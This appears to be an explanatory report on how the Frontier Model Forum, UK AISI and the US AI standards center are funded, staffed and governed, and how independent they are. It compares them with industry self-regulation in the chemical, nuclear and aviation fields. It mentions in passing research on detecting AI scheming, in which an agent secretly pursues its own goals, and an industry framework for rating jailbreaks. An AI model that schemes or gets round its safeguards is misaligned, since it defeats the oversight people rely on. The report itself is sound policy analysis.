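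The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked Americans the broader question of who should determine how such AI develops. International scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations were the top three choices, and the companies building the technology came fourth. The institute has a strong view on the subject, but as in Gallup's poll, companies ranked below both scientists and the government.

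Distrust of industry was clearer still in a July 2026 poll of 1,690 US adults, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% thought industry-drafted regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. Some 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky one, an authority the US center does not have.

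These polls also show dissatisfaction with the government. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 76% of Americans said that businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI, and 74% said that the government was doing too little to regulate it, according to RetailWire's *Majority of Americans Believe Businesses, Gov't Aren't Doing Enough on AI Standards*. The second complaint is about too little government action, so it is not necessarily a reason to prefer an industry body.

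British opinion looks similar. About three in five Britons have an unfavorable view of AI companies (Hale, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, 2026). Social Europe describes a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries in which majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom, though the survey predates most of the events that now dominate the debate. UK AISI is neither independent of ministers nor a regulator, so the British government has not yet created the body that most British respondents wanted.

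The best recent evidence from outside rich countries is Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026). Pew surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income places between February 8 and May 13, 2026, and asked how much they trusted China, the United States and the EU to regulate AI effectively. The median share who trusted China was 43%, against 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. In half the places, people trusted their own country more than any of the three. Singapore is the only one of the 12 that belongs to the international network of institutes.

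A year earlier, in a different set of 25 countries, Pew Research Center had found the EU most trusted and China least. The two results suggest that an institute that seems trustworthy to people in Berlin may not seem so to people in Dhaka. They don't show that opinions changed, because the countries were different.

Many people who answer such questions may also be reporting what they think of the country, rather than judging what its regulators do. Among Peruvians with a favorable view of China, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with an unfavorable view, and Pew Research Center found the same pattern for all three powers. If so, a state institute's reputation abroad could rise or fall with its government's foreign policy, however well it tests models.

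## Who pays for these bodies, and who works in them?

AI companies pay for the Frontier Model Forum, and taxpayers pay for UK AISI and the US center. UK AISI has about 100 employees and far more money than the other two. All three rely on people who have worked for AI companies or could easily get a job at one, because hardly anyone else knows how to test a frontier model.

### Budgets and headcounts

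The Frontier Model Forum is tiny compared with its members. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. These totals are consistent with a flat fee of $500,000 per company, since the Forum began with four members and now has six. Its tax filing for July 2023 to June 2024, republished on the website Siviq, shows that nearly all of that year's income came from dues and that the Forum spent about $1 million, a fifth of it on lawyers. The filing lists one employee, the executive director, and mentions a first hire under him in March 2024. The later annual report gives no headcount.

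UK AISI received £66 million for 2025/26 from its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to DSIT's research allocations. The government then set aside £240 million for the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, as announced in *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. That averages £60 million a year, £6 million less than in 2025/26. But *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, reports that ministers promised an additional £120 million in October 2026. If the government spread this evenly over the same four years, the average would rise to £90 million a year.

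The New York Times put the institute's staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, in a report that The Indian Express republished. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 puts the technical staff alone at more than 100.

The US center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. Transformer puts its funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies. The center did have about $15 million to spend, but the $10 million from Congress is a better guide to its long-term position because the loan covers only two years.

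Transformer also reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had almost six times the US center's funding. This is accurate if the US figure includes the loan. At the exchange rate The New York Times used that spring, UK AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, or 5.9 times the US center's $15 million. Without the loan, the ratio is almost nine. The Associated Press estimated that the US center gets about one-eighth of the British budget, which is consistent with the £60 million average and the $10 million appropriation.

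Transformer's other claim, that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US center, is harder to check because Transformer gives no headcount for the US center. If UK AISI had about 100 employees, the US center would have had no more than about 33. The US center may be smaller now, since the Associated Press reported further departures in November.

| Body | Latest funding | Source | Latest headcount | Source |
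|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | $3 million in revenue, 2025 financial year | Frontier Model Forum, December 2025 | One employee, plus a first hire in March 2024 | Tax filing on Siviq, signed February 2025 |
| UK AISI | £240 million over four years, plus £120 million | UK government, 2025; The Straits Times, October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | DSIT, report for 2025–26 |
| US center | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan | Associated Press, November 2026; Transformer, July 2026 | About 33 at most, by inference | Transformer, July 2026 |

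### How money works as a lever

A funder can influence a body without giving it orders, because the body's managers know who will decide on next year's money and can guess what would annoy that funder. The pressure is greater when funding must be renewed often and when the body would struggle to find another funder.

The Frontier Model Forum would struggle to replace a member that left, because few companies qualify for membership. If all six members pay the same, each supplies a sixth of the revenue. Their three-year commitments make it harder for a member to leave over one disagreement. The Forum also had about $975,000 in net assets in June 2024, nearly a year's spending at the time. It could probably survive one resignation, but it would be in serious trouble if three members left together.

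The Frontier Model Forum also controls money for other researchers. Its four founders and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in 2023. An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, which put some distance between the companies and the researchers. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. That November, the Forum awarded $5.2 million to 11 recipients. Some of this money pays for tests of dangerous capabilities, so the developers' association now manages grants for work that could embarrass developers.

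Congress votes on the US center's funding every year, and the 2024 CFG survey warned that this left the center exposed to short-term politics. So far Congress has kept the appropriation flat, although models have become much more capable. Obernolte, the sponsor of H.R. 9363, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million a year than the bill's $20 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for the larger sum and then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew exactly what the center would need. According to Transformer, a House rule also prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

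UK AISI's four-year funding settlement gives it more protection. Managers can offer jobs and start long projects without waiting for the next budget, and a minister who wanted to punish the institute would have to revise a published figure. Ministers can revise it, and did so in October 2026, although in the institute's favor.

Some of the pressure for bigger budgets comes from industry. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the US center more money, according to the Associated Press. The British trade association techUK had lobbied for more funding for UK AISI, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) welcomed the extra £120 million as a win. The political philosopher Rob Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, gives a plausible explanation. Voluntary government testing lets companies say that they are not the only judges of their own products, and it may help them if someone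 sues after a disaster. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to want a competent tester, but less reason to want one that can block a release.

Companies also contribute directly to state research. Britain's new biosecurity program will receive £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in AI credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits are for the companies' own models (TechRadar, *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*). They probably cost the donors much less than £200 million to provide, and scientists who build their work around a donated model may find it hard to switch. The program is separate from UK AISI, but the same ministers oversee both.

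UK AISI has a closer financial tie to industry through its Alignment Project, a fund for outside research whose backers include Anthropic and OpenAI. If one of them withdrew, the fund's researchers would have less money, but the institute could still test models with its public funding. This is much less worrying than if companies paid for the tests, but it gives the institute one more reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models it examines.

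### Where the staff come from

UK AISI hired quickly from frontier AI developers. Within 81 days, its recruits had more than 50 years of combined experience at those companies, according to CFG, and Leung soon joined from OpenAI. The EU AI Office was much slower, and CFG found that it still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit more than 100 days after its launch.

The British institute also recruits from universities and the intelligence agencies. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, leads the red team that The New York Times watched at work. He joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director, according to Transformer. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell,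 who signed that month's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Leung had become vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also advises the prime minister on AI.

People from intelligence agencies are less likely to favor a developer, but they bring ties to the security services. An institute staffed mostly by them might put more effort into studying the risk of cyberattacks than risks such as bad medical advice. Institutes can also get experienced staff through exchanges with each other. Britain and Australia agreed to an exchange in 2026, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.

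Reich was roughly the US center's fifth hire. He started in April 2024, on the same day as Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI. Reich says Congress had given the center no money, so the Commerce Department set it up with leftover funds, which he compares to change found in a couch. His account probably describes the first months better than the whole period, since FedScoop reports that the center received $10 million in fiscal 2024.

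Reich cost the government nothing because Stanford, which lent him to the center until January 2025, kept paying him. He says this arrangement baffles people from other countries. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows universities and certain non-profits, but not companies, to lend staff to federal agencies in this way. This helps a poorly funded agency get expertise it could not otherwise afford, but a non-profit lender may depend on donors with strong views about AI or a financial stake in it. A Senate bill from February 2026 would require audits of temporary fellows and make it easier to hire AI experts directly, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

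A background in industry can also count against someone. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the center's director. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, according to a biography by the Federation of American Scientists. His staff is small, and most of the technical knowledge comes from experts at member companies, who stay on their employers' payrolls. In late 2025 the Forum advertised for a *Director of Programs* to run workshops with these experts and turn the discussions into guidelines. The Forum can draw on current knowledge this way for very little money, but few of its own staff could tell if a company's expert had left something out.

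### What the testers earn

Government testers could earn much more at an AI developer. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that this pay gap makes it especially hard for the US center to recruit, and he suggested bringing experts into government for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop.

In 2025, UK AISI advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year (about $87,000 to $193,000). The US government capped most civil-service salaries at just under $200,000. Anthropic was advertising research jobs in San Francisco with salaries of more than $300,000. Shares make the gap larger, and much larger if the company's value rises.

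The Forum pays its director, Meserole, more than either government pays most of its testers. Its tax filing lists $288,172 in officer pay for the year to June 2024, all of it to him. He started in October 2023, so his pay for a full year would be about $380,000, unless the total included one-off payments.

Low pay has not stopped UK AISI from hiring good people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, list bringing technical talent into government among the institute's main achievements. Some people want to do public service, and its testers can examine unreleased models from several rival companies, which no single developer can offer. But employees who accept a low salary for two or three years in their mid-twenties may not accept it a decade later, when they have children and a mortgage.

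### The revolving door

An institute that hires from AI companies gets testers who know where the weaknesses are, but they may be lenient toward a former or future employer. If it refused to hire from the companies and forbade its staff to join one later, its testers would be very independent but probably not very good. Elizabeth Kelly, the US center's first director, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic, whose models the center tests. Nothing suggests that she favored the company while in office, but outsiders have no good way to check.

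Researchers have studied this problem, called the revolving door, in older agencies. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient toward other likely employers. These patents were of lower quality, judging by how often later patents cited them.

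In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers across 284 civil cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. Their results mostly support the idea that the prospect of a private job makes lawyers more aggressive, because tough cases are a good way to show their skill. They also found some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

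AI testing resembles both jobs. Someone who breaks a model's safeguards in six hours has shown the developer why it should hire her, so she has a strong reason to try hard. She has less reason to be tough when she helps decide how serious the flaw is or whether to make it public. If this is right, the revolving door is more likely to weaken the reports than the tests. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, offending one also closes off much of the job market.

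Even if testers remain impartial, an institute may have trouble keeping them, because AI companies have been in a boom for as long as the institutes have existed. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that American bank regulators lost more staff to the private sector during booms.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

The Forum requires board members to sign a statement each year that they have read its conflict-of-interest policy and agree to follow it. Certain people must also disclose financial interests and family ties that could cause a conflict. The policy summary in the Forum's tax filing includes no duty to step aside from a decision and no cooling-off period before someone may take a job with an interested company. The Forum also reported in the filing that it had no whistleblower policy.

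Such a policy can catch a board member who steers a contract to a relative, but it does little about the more obvious conflict of the Forum's board members working for the companies whose safety practices it discusses.

Staff at the US center are subject to the same ethics laws as other federal employees. It is a crime for them to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests, including shares they own, or the interests of a company with which they are negotiating a job. After they leave, they may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on, and senior officials also face a one-year limit on contacting their old department. These rules for former staff mostly restrict lobbying and would not normally stop a tester from leaving the center and immediately starting work at a developer.

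UK AISI's staff are civil servants in a government department, so the general civil service rules apply to them. They must declare relevant interests, and the Business Appointment Rules can require them to get permission before taking certain outside jobs. The government may attach conditions or impose a wait of up to two years. A strict waiting period would give the public more reason to trust the institute's tests, but it would put off some of the people best able to run them, who already give up a lot of money to join. A shorter ban on testing models from a former employer, or from a company where the tester is applying for a job, would deter far fewer of them.

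## Can an industry body act against the companies that fund it?

The Frontier Model Forum's member companies pay for it, appoint its board and supply most of its technical experts. It has no published procedure for punishing them. The Forum can still be useful, since companies sometimes want the same thing as the public. But industry bodies elsewhere have disciplined their members mostly when a regulator, an insurer or another outsider with leverage penalized bad behavior.

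### Who controls the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a Delaware corporation, and each voting member appoints one person to its board, according to the tax filing on Siviq. In December 2025 the Forum listed six board members, one each from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least four of them work on policy or public affairs, so their regular jobs include representing their employers' interests to governments. In the year to June 2024, the Forum paid the companies' representatives nothing and reported that each spent about an hour a week on its business.

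The filing lists four of the five voting board members at that time as independent. The fifth was apparently the executive director, Chris Meserole. On an American tax form, "independent" means roughly that someone receives no pay from the organization and does no significant business with it, so a vice president of a member company can qualify.

The four founding companies announced Meserole's selection in October 2023. The Forum has not said publicly how it would replace him, but it reported in the filing that no governance decisions need approval from outside the board, so the board can presumably dismiss him. If he wanted to expose a member's failings, he would need the support of a board on which that member has a vote.

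The members also have a large say in the agenda because their staff sit on the working groups that handle much of the Forum's work. In late 2026 the Forum released a system for rating jailbreaks, repeatable tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Security experts from the member companies developed it, according to a statement by Anthropic's head of public affairs in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Anyone may comment until December 21, but the Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members". The companies therefore help decide how serious flaws in their own products are rated. However, they understand these flaws better than anyone else and might ignore a rating system written without them.

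The advisory board that the Frontier Model Forum's founders promised could have slightly offset the companies' influence. In 2024 the Forum still planned to include people from universities and civil society, but it has since removed the plan from its governance page. The board could not have overruled the companies, but its members could have resigned publicly if ignored.

### Joining, leaving and breaking a promise

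The Frontier Model Forum's membership page doesn't explain who judges an applicant's evidence about its safety processes, whether members must resubmit it, or how a company can leave. If the three-year minimum for financial support starts when a company joins, Amazon and Meta, which joined in 2024, could leave in 2027, and the founders may already be able to.

The Forum's published rules include no penalty for misconduct such as releasing a model after it failed a safety review. Its bylaws may contain one, since most associations have some way to remove a member, but a penalty outsiders don't know about does little to earn their trust.

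Expulsion would have some force, because the company would presumably lose access to the confidential warnings members exchange. But that company is perhaps the one that needs the warnings most, and the Forum would lose its dues. The other members might reasonably prefer to keep a careless company in the Forum, where they can at least talk to it.

### Who chooses the AI Safety Fund's grantees

The AI Safety Fund was more independent at first. The Meridian Institute, its original administrator, awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in the first round. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* calls them "solicited grantees", so the fund evidently approached researchers rather than holding an open competition. The same document mentions an advisory committee only in connection with publicizing the results.

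The second round was more open but less independent. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024, while Meridian still ran it, and the Forum made the awards after taking over. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 projects were chosen from more than 100 proposals after a "rigorous review process". The announcement does not name the reviewers or their employers, so outsiders can't tell whether company staff helped choose.

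The fund does not appear to have chosen its recipients to flatter the industry. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, received money for ways to detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals. A first-round grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Götting and colleagues (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The result was uncomfortable for OpenAI, one of the fund's donors, and the Forum still presents the test as an achievement. But the grant dates from Meridian's time, so it is better evidence for the old arrangement than for the new one.

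The 2024 terms restricted the money to research on models that companies had already deployed, so grantees could not use it to find problems before release. The choice of reviewers may also matter less in the future, because the two rounds used about $9.2 million of the $12 million fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page reserves the remainder for narrow projects on "urgent bottlenecks" but does not explain who decides what is urgent.

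### Free riding and joining for the reputation

Even a board of outsiders would face free riding, one of two standard problems of industry clubs, in which a company benefits from other companies' efforts without contributing.

Suppose each of six AI companies can spend $10 million on extra safety work. The work makes a disaster less likely, which protects the whole industry from lost customers and harsh new laws. Each company's work is worth $4 million to every one of the six. If they all do it, each gets $24 million in benefits, for a net gain of $14 million. But a company that quietly skips the work while the other five do it gets $20 million and spends nothing. Skipping the work leaves a company $6 million better off whatever the others do, so all six may skip it and get nothing, even though they would all prefer that everyone did the work.

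A penalty of more than $6 million would deter cheating if inspectors caught every cheat. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to be more than $12 million. A club with no inspectors could not deter cheating with any penalty and would have to rely on its members' honesty.

The other problem is adverse selection, in which weak performers join for the reputation. Suppose three of the six companies are careful and three are careless. A reputation for being careful is worth $10 million a year in sales, and one for being careless is worth $2 million. Customers can't tell which companies are careful, so they judge them by club membership. As long as only the careful companies belong, membership brings each of them $10 million a year.

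Then the careless companies join, and customers eventually learn that only half the members are careful. Membership is now worth the average, $6 million. Each careless company has gained $4 million, less its dues, and each careful company has lost $4 million. The careful companies therefore have less reason to spend money on being careful.

The Forum's entry conditions offer some protection against adverse selection but little against free riding, because a company can be careful when it applies and neglect safety two years later. Its small size helps with both problems, since six companies can watch each other more easily than 200 can, though they can see only what their rivals publish or choose to share.

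### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, accidents and safe handling. The association required its members to follow Responsible Care but did not require outside inspections in the program's first decade.

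King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They used the emissions that about 3,600 plants had reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency, weighting each chemical by its toxicity, to check whether each plant polluted more or less than expected for its size and line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to be in the program, which is consistent with adverse selection. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, which suggests free riding.

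Firms that join a self-regulation program may differ from those that don't in ways not recorded in the data. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that plants in the program raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside it.

In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists found the opposite for accidents, estimating that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69%, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbors.

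If AI companies behave similarly, the Forum should be fairly good at helping members prevent theft of their models, which would cost them a lot of money. It would be less reliable on dangers that mostly affect other people, such as a model that gives a stranger useful advice about pathogens. A bad enough disaster would hurt the company too, but an executive with a release date next month may not give that risk much weight.

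In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programs, including Responsible Care. The forestry association's program, which had removed members for failing to comply, attracted relatively clean firms. Four programs are too few to prove much, but the result fits the theory that a believable threat of expulsion keeps weak performers from joining.

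### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more optimistic about industry bodies. They draw lessons for the Forum from nuclear power and aviation, where they think industry consortia have been key to improving safety. Their examples are useful because companies in these industries had good reasons to take the consortia seriously.

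The nuclear case began in March 1979 with a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced people from other utilities, and it watches the staff at work, interviews them and compares the plant with the best in the industry. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It does not publish the ratings, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a bad rating makes insurance more expensive.

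Utility executives sit on INPO's board, so the industry governs INPO much as AI companies govern the Forum. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that the executives were still willing to criticize each other because they believed another serious accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry, so each had a stake in how the worst plant performed.

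Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that peer pressure was sometimes too weak on its own. INPO criticized the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. While the shutdown was costing the utility money every day, INPO sent its board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left.

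INPO's president, James Ellis, told the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s. By 2010 it usually had none. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Still, this is a much better record than Responsible Care's.

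### The airlines' joint safety work

The main American example in aviation is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which began work in the late 1990s. It is closer to a hybrid than an industry-led body, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, leads it jointly with industry. Manufacturers and unions also take part.

The team studies accidents and near misses, estimates how many deaths each remedy would prevent, and picks the most promising. Its members then adopt them and track the results. The FAA can also make a remedy compulsory, as it did in 2000 when it ordered airlines to install improved systems that warn pilots they are about to fly into the ground.

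The team aimed to cut the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 80% within ten years. According to the FAA, the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But the FAA helped run the program, and fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can change the rate a lot. A crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, just after the period ended. Still, American airlines did become much safer over these years, and few people in the field deny that the joint work contributed.

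Airlines compete hard for passengers, so this example is evidence against the objection to the Forum that fierce rivals can't cooperate on safety. The nuclear example is weaker evidence, because most American utilities had regional monopolies in 1979 and lost little by sharing their methods.

### Which conditions does the Forum meet?

| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO | Aviation safety team | Frontier Model Forum |
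|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone checks what members do | Mostly self-assessment | Regular visits by peers | Shared safety data | Evidence at entry; no published checks later |
| Poor performance has a cost | Rarely | Insurance premiums and pressure from other executives | FAA enforcement | No published penalty |
| A regulator supports the body's work | Regulators existed but did not run or enforce the program | The regulator can close a plant | The regulator helps lead it | No formal link to a regulator |
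| Most of the industry belongs | No | Yes | Yes | Six companies, without xAI or the Chinese developers |
| One company's disaster hurts the others | Partly | Strongly | Strongly | Probably |

The Forum is weakest on the first two points. It sends no one to inspect Anthropic or Google, and no insurer is known to charge a member more because of the Forum's findings. INPO has several hundred staff to do this work, far more than the Forum.

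The Forum's members face stronger regulation than they did at its founding. The European Commission can now fine developers and restrict their models, which gives members a reason to prevent each other's worst mistakes. But no law requires members to act on the Forum's advice, and the US center has no power to shut down a developer's operations.

AI companies may not share a common fate the way nuclear utilities did. A catastrophe involving one company's model would probably bring strict laws for all of them. But a smaller failure might simply send customers to a rival, which would then have little reason to help prevent it.

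The Forum does avoid one conflict of interest that some other industry bodies have had, because it has a policy against lobbying. Its 2023–24 tax filing is consistent with that policy, and reported no lobbying beyond a small in-house amount that the form caps at $2,000. By contrast, the Deepwater Horizon commission concluded in 2011 that the American Petroleum Institute could not be a reliable source of drilling safety standards while it was also the oil industry's main lobbyist.

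### The argument for a voluntary forum

Defenders of the Forum argue that a body with strong powers would be much less useful than the present one. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a House subcommittee that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. A company may tell five rivals about a new jailbreak the day it finds one, but call its lawyers first if disclosing it could lead to a penalty. INPO and the aviation industry also keep much of their safety information confidential for this reason.

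Expertise is also a fairly good argument for industry bodies, since a new public body would take years to hire people with comparable experience. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that companies have used information from other members to improve their safeguards, though outsiders cannot verify this.

The argument about speed is weaker. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, 20 months after its launch. The nuclear utilities founded INPO within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, but the accident had given them a stronger reason to hurry.

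Critics can also point out that Meserole's advice was convenient for the Forum. He promised the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures, then recommended strengthening existing channels, including the Forum's own, rather than creating entirely new ones. He may well be right, but an organization can influence policy without meeting the legal definition of lobbying. If lawmakers concluded that the Forum was handling the problem adequately, they might delay the kind of regulation that made industry bodies effective in other fields.

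Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, supports cooperation because he fears competition will push companies to neglect safety. He praises the Forum for coordinating principles and sharing some information, but thinks direct agreements between companies are better suited to binding commitments. Under one such agreement, rivals would pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold.

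Antitrust law makes this harder. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint pause could look like one. A group of large companies that shut out a rival for failing its safety rules could face a similar complaint. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies from cooperating, and he wants Congress or the antitrust agencies to define what cooperation is allowed. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance, but only on sharing information. The members would probably need this kind of assurance from the government before they gave the Forum real power over them.

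## How far can governments and AI companies steer a state institute?

State institutes avoid the Frontier Model Forum's most obvious conflict of interest, because AI companies do not appoint the institutes' leaders. Politicians control the institutes' appointments, budgets and instructions, and in 2026 the Trump administration used that control over the US center several times. AI companies have less direct ways to influence the institutes, and it is harder to tell whether they have succeeded.

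### How to score formal independence

In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi (2005) used his own index to compare 106 regulators in 17 West European countries, in fields from telecommunications to food safety. The index measures how well the written rules protect a regulator from elected politicians. Its 21 items fall into five groups: the agency's head, its management board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organization, and its powers.

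Each item is scored from 0 to 1. For example, a term of more than eight years for the head scores 1, a five-year term scores 0.60, and no fixed term scores 0. The overall score is the average of the five group scores, so the single item on powers counts as much as all six items on the head combined.

The average regulator scored 0.41 for independence and the highest scored 0.83. About a fifth scored 0 because a ministry did the regulating itself. Without those cases, the average would be about 0.52. Regulators of telecommunications and electricity scored about twice as high as those in health, food safety and the environment. Gilardi thinks this is because governments need private investors to believe that the rules will not change after they have built a power station.

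Oddly, the index gives a regulator full marks for being funded by fees from the companies it oversees, which protects it from politicians but hardly from the companies. The item on powers is also questionable, because an adviser whom nobody could dismiss would still score 0 on it. Hanretty and Koop (2011), in *Measuring Regulators′ Statutory Independence*, used data on 175 agencies to argue that such measures have conceptual and methodological flaws.

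### The scores of the US center and UK AISI

The scores in this table were calculated for this reference. Neither institute has a management board with legal authority over it, so the calculation leaves out that group and averages the other four.

| Item | What earns 1.00 | US center | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head's term of office | More than eight years | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Who appoints the head | The management board | 0.00 | 0.00 |
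| Dismissal of the head | Impossible | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Other government posts for the head | Forbidden | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reappointment of the head | Forbidden | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Independence as a condition of appointment | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Average: head** | | **0.06** | **0.06** |
| Formal statement of independence | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Duties to the government | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Duties to the legislature | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
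| Who, besides a court, can overturn decisions | Nobody | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Average: relations with politicians** | | **0.25** | **0.25** |
| Source of the budget | Fees from industry | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Control of the budget | The agency | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Internal organization | The agency decides | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hiring and firing of staff | The agency decides | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Average: finances and organization** | | **0.13** | **0.13** |
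| **Regulatory powers** | The agency alone regulates | **0.00** | **0.00** |
| **Overall score** | | **0.11** | **0.11** |

Both institutes score about a quarter of the European average, and even that is too high. They earn 0.33 on dismissal because the index gives partial credit when no statute covers dismissing an institute's head. They earn a full point on duties to the legislature because, without founding statutes, they have no statutory reporting duty of their own, though in practice ministers answer for them. They earn half a point on staffing because they recruit their own specialists, but under government-wide rules.

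The British scores are less certain, because they depend on the assumption that UK AISI's directors have the same position as the heads of other units in a ministry. Under Gilardi's method, both institutes would score 0 if they counted as parts of a ministry, as they arguably should. They would score about 0.15 on a more generous reading of the items on the head's term and on internal organization. Neither institute would score close to a typical independent regulator on any reasonable reading.

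Some of these features are common even among regulators. Commbox's *Being an Independent Regulator* summarizes a survey in which 88% of regulators received their budgets annually and the executive appointed most of the regulators' heads. Regulators usually have other protections, though. A law that gave an institute's head a five-year term, allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, and declared the institute independent would roughly double the institute's score, to 0.21. The bill to establish the US center by law sets no term for its head and no limits on dismissal.

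### Independence on paper and in practice

Written rules are a fairly poor guide to how independent an agency is in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compare formal independence with independence in practice for 16 European regulators. They find a weak positive relationship that is not statistically significant, with formal independence explaining about 5% of the variation. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while the reverse was true of the Dutch telecommunications regulator.

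Sixteen cases are too few to rule out a real effect. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop used appointments of agency chief executives as a proxy for political influence. They concluded that formal independence matters, as do the rule of law and the number of political actors who can block a change.

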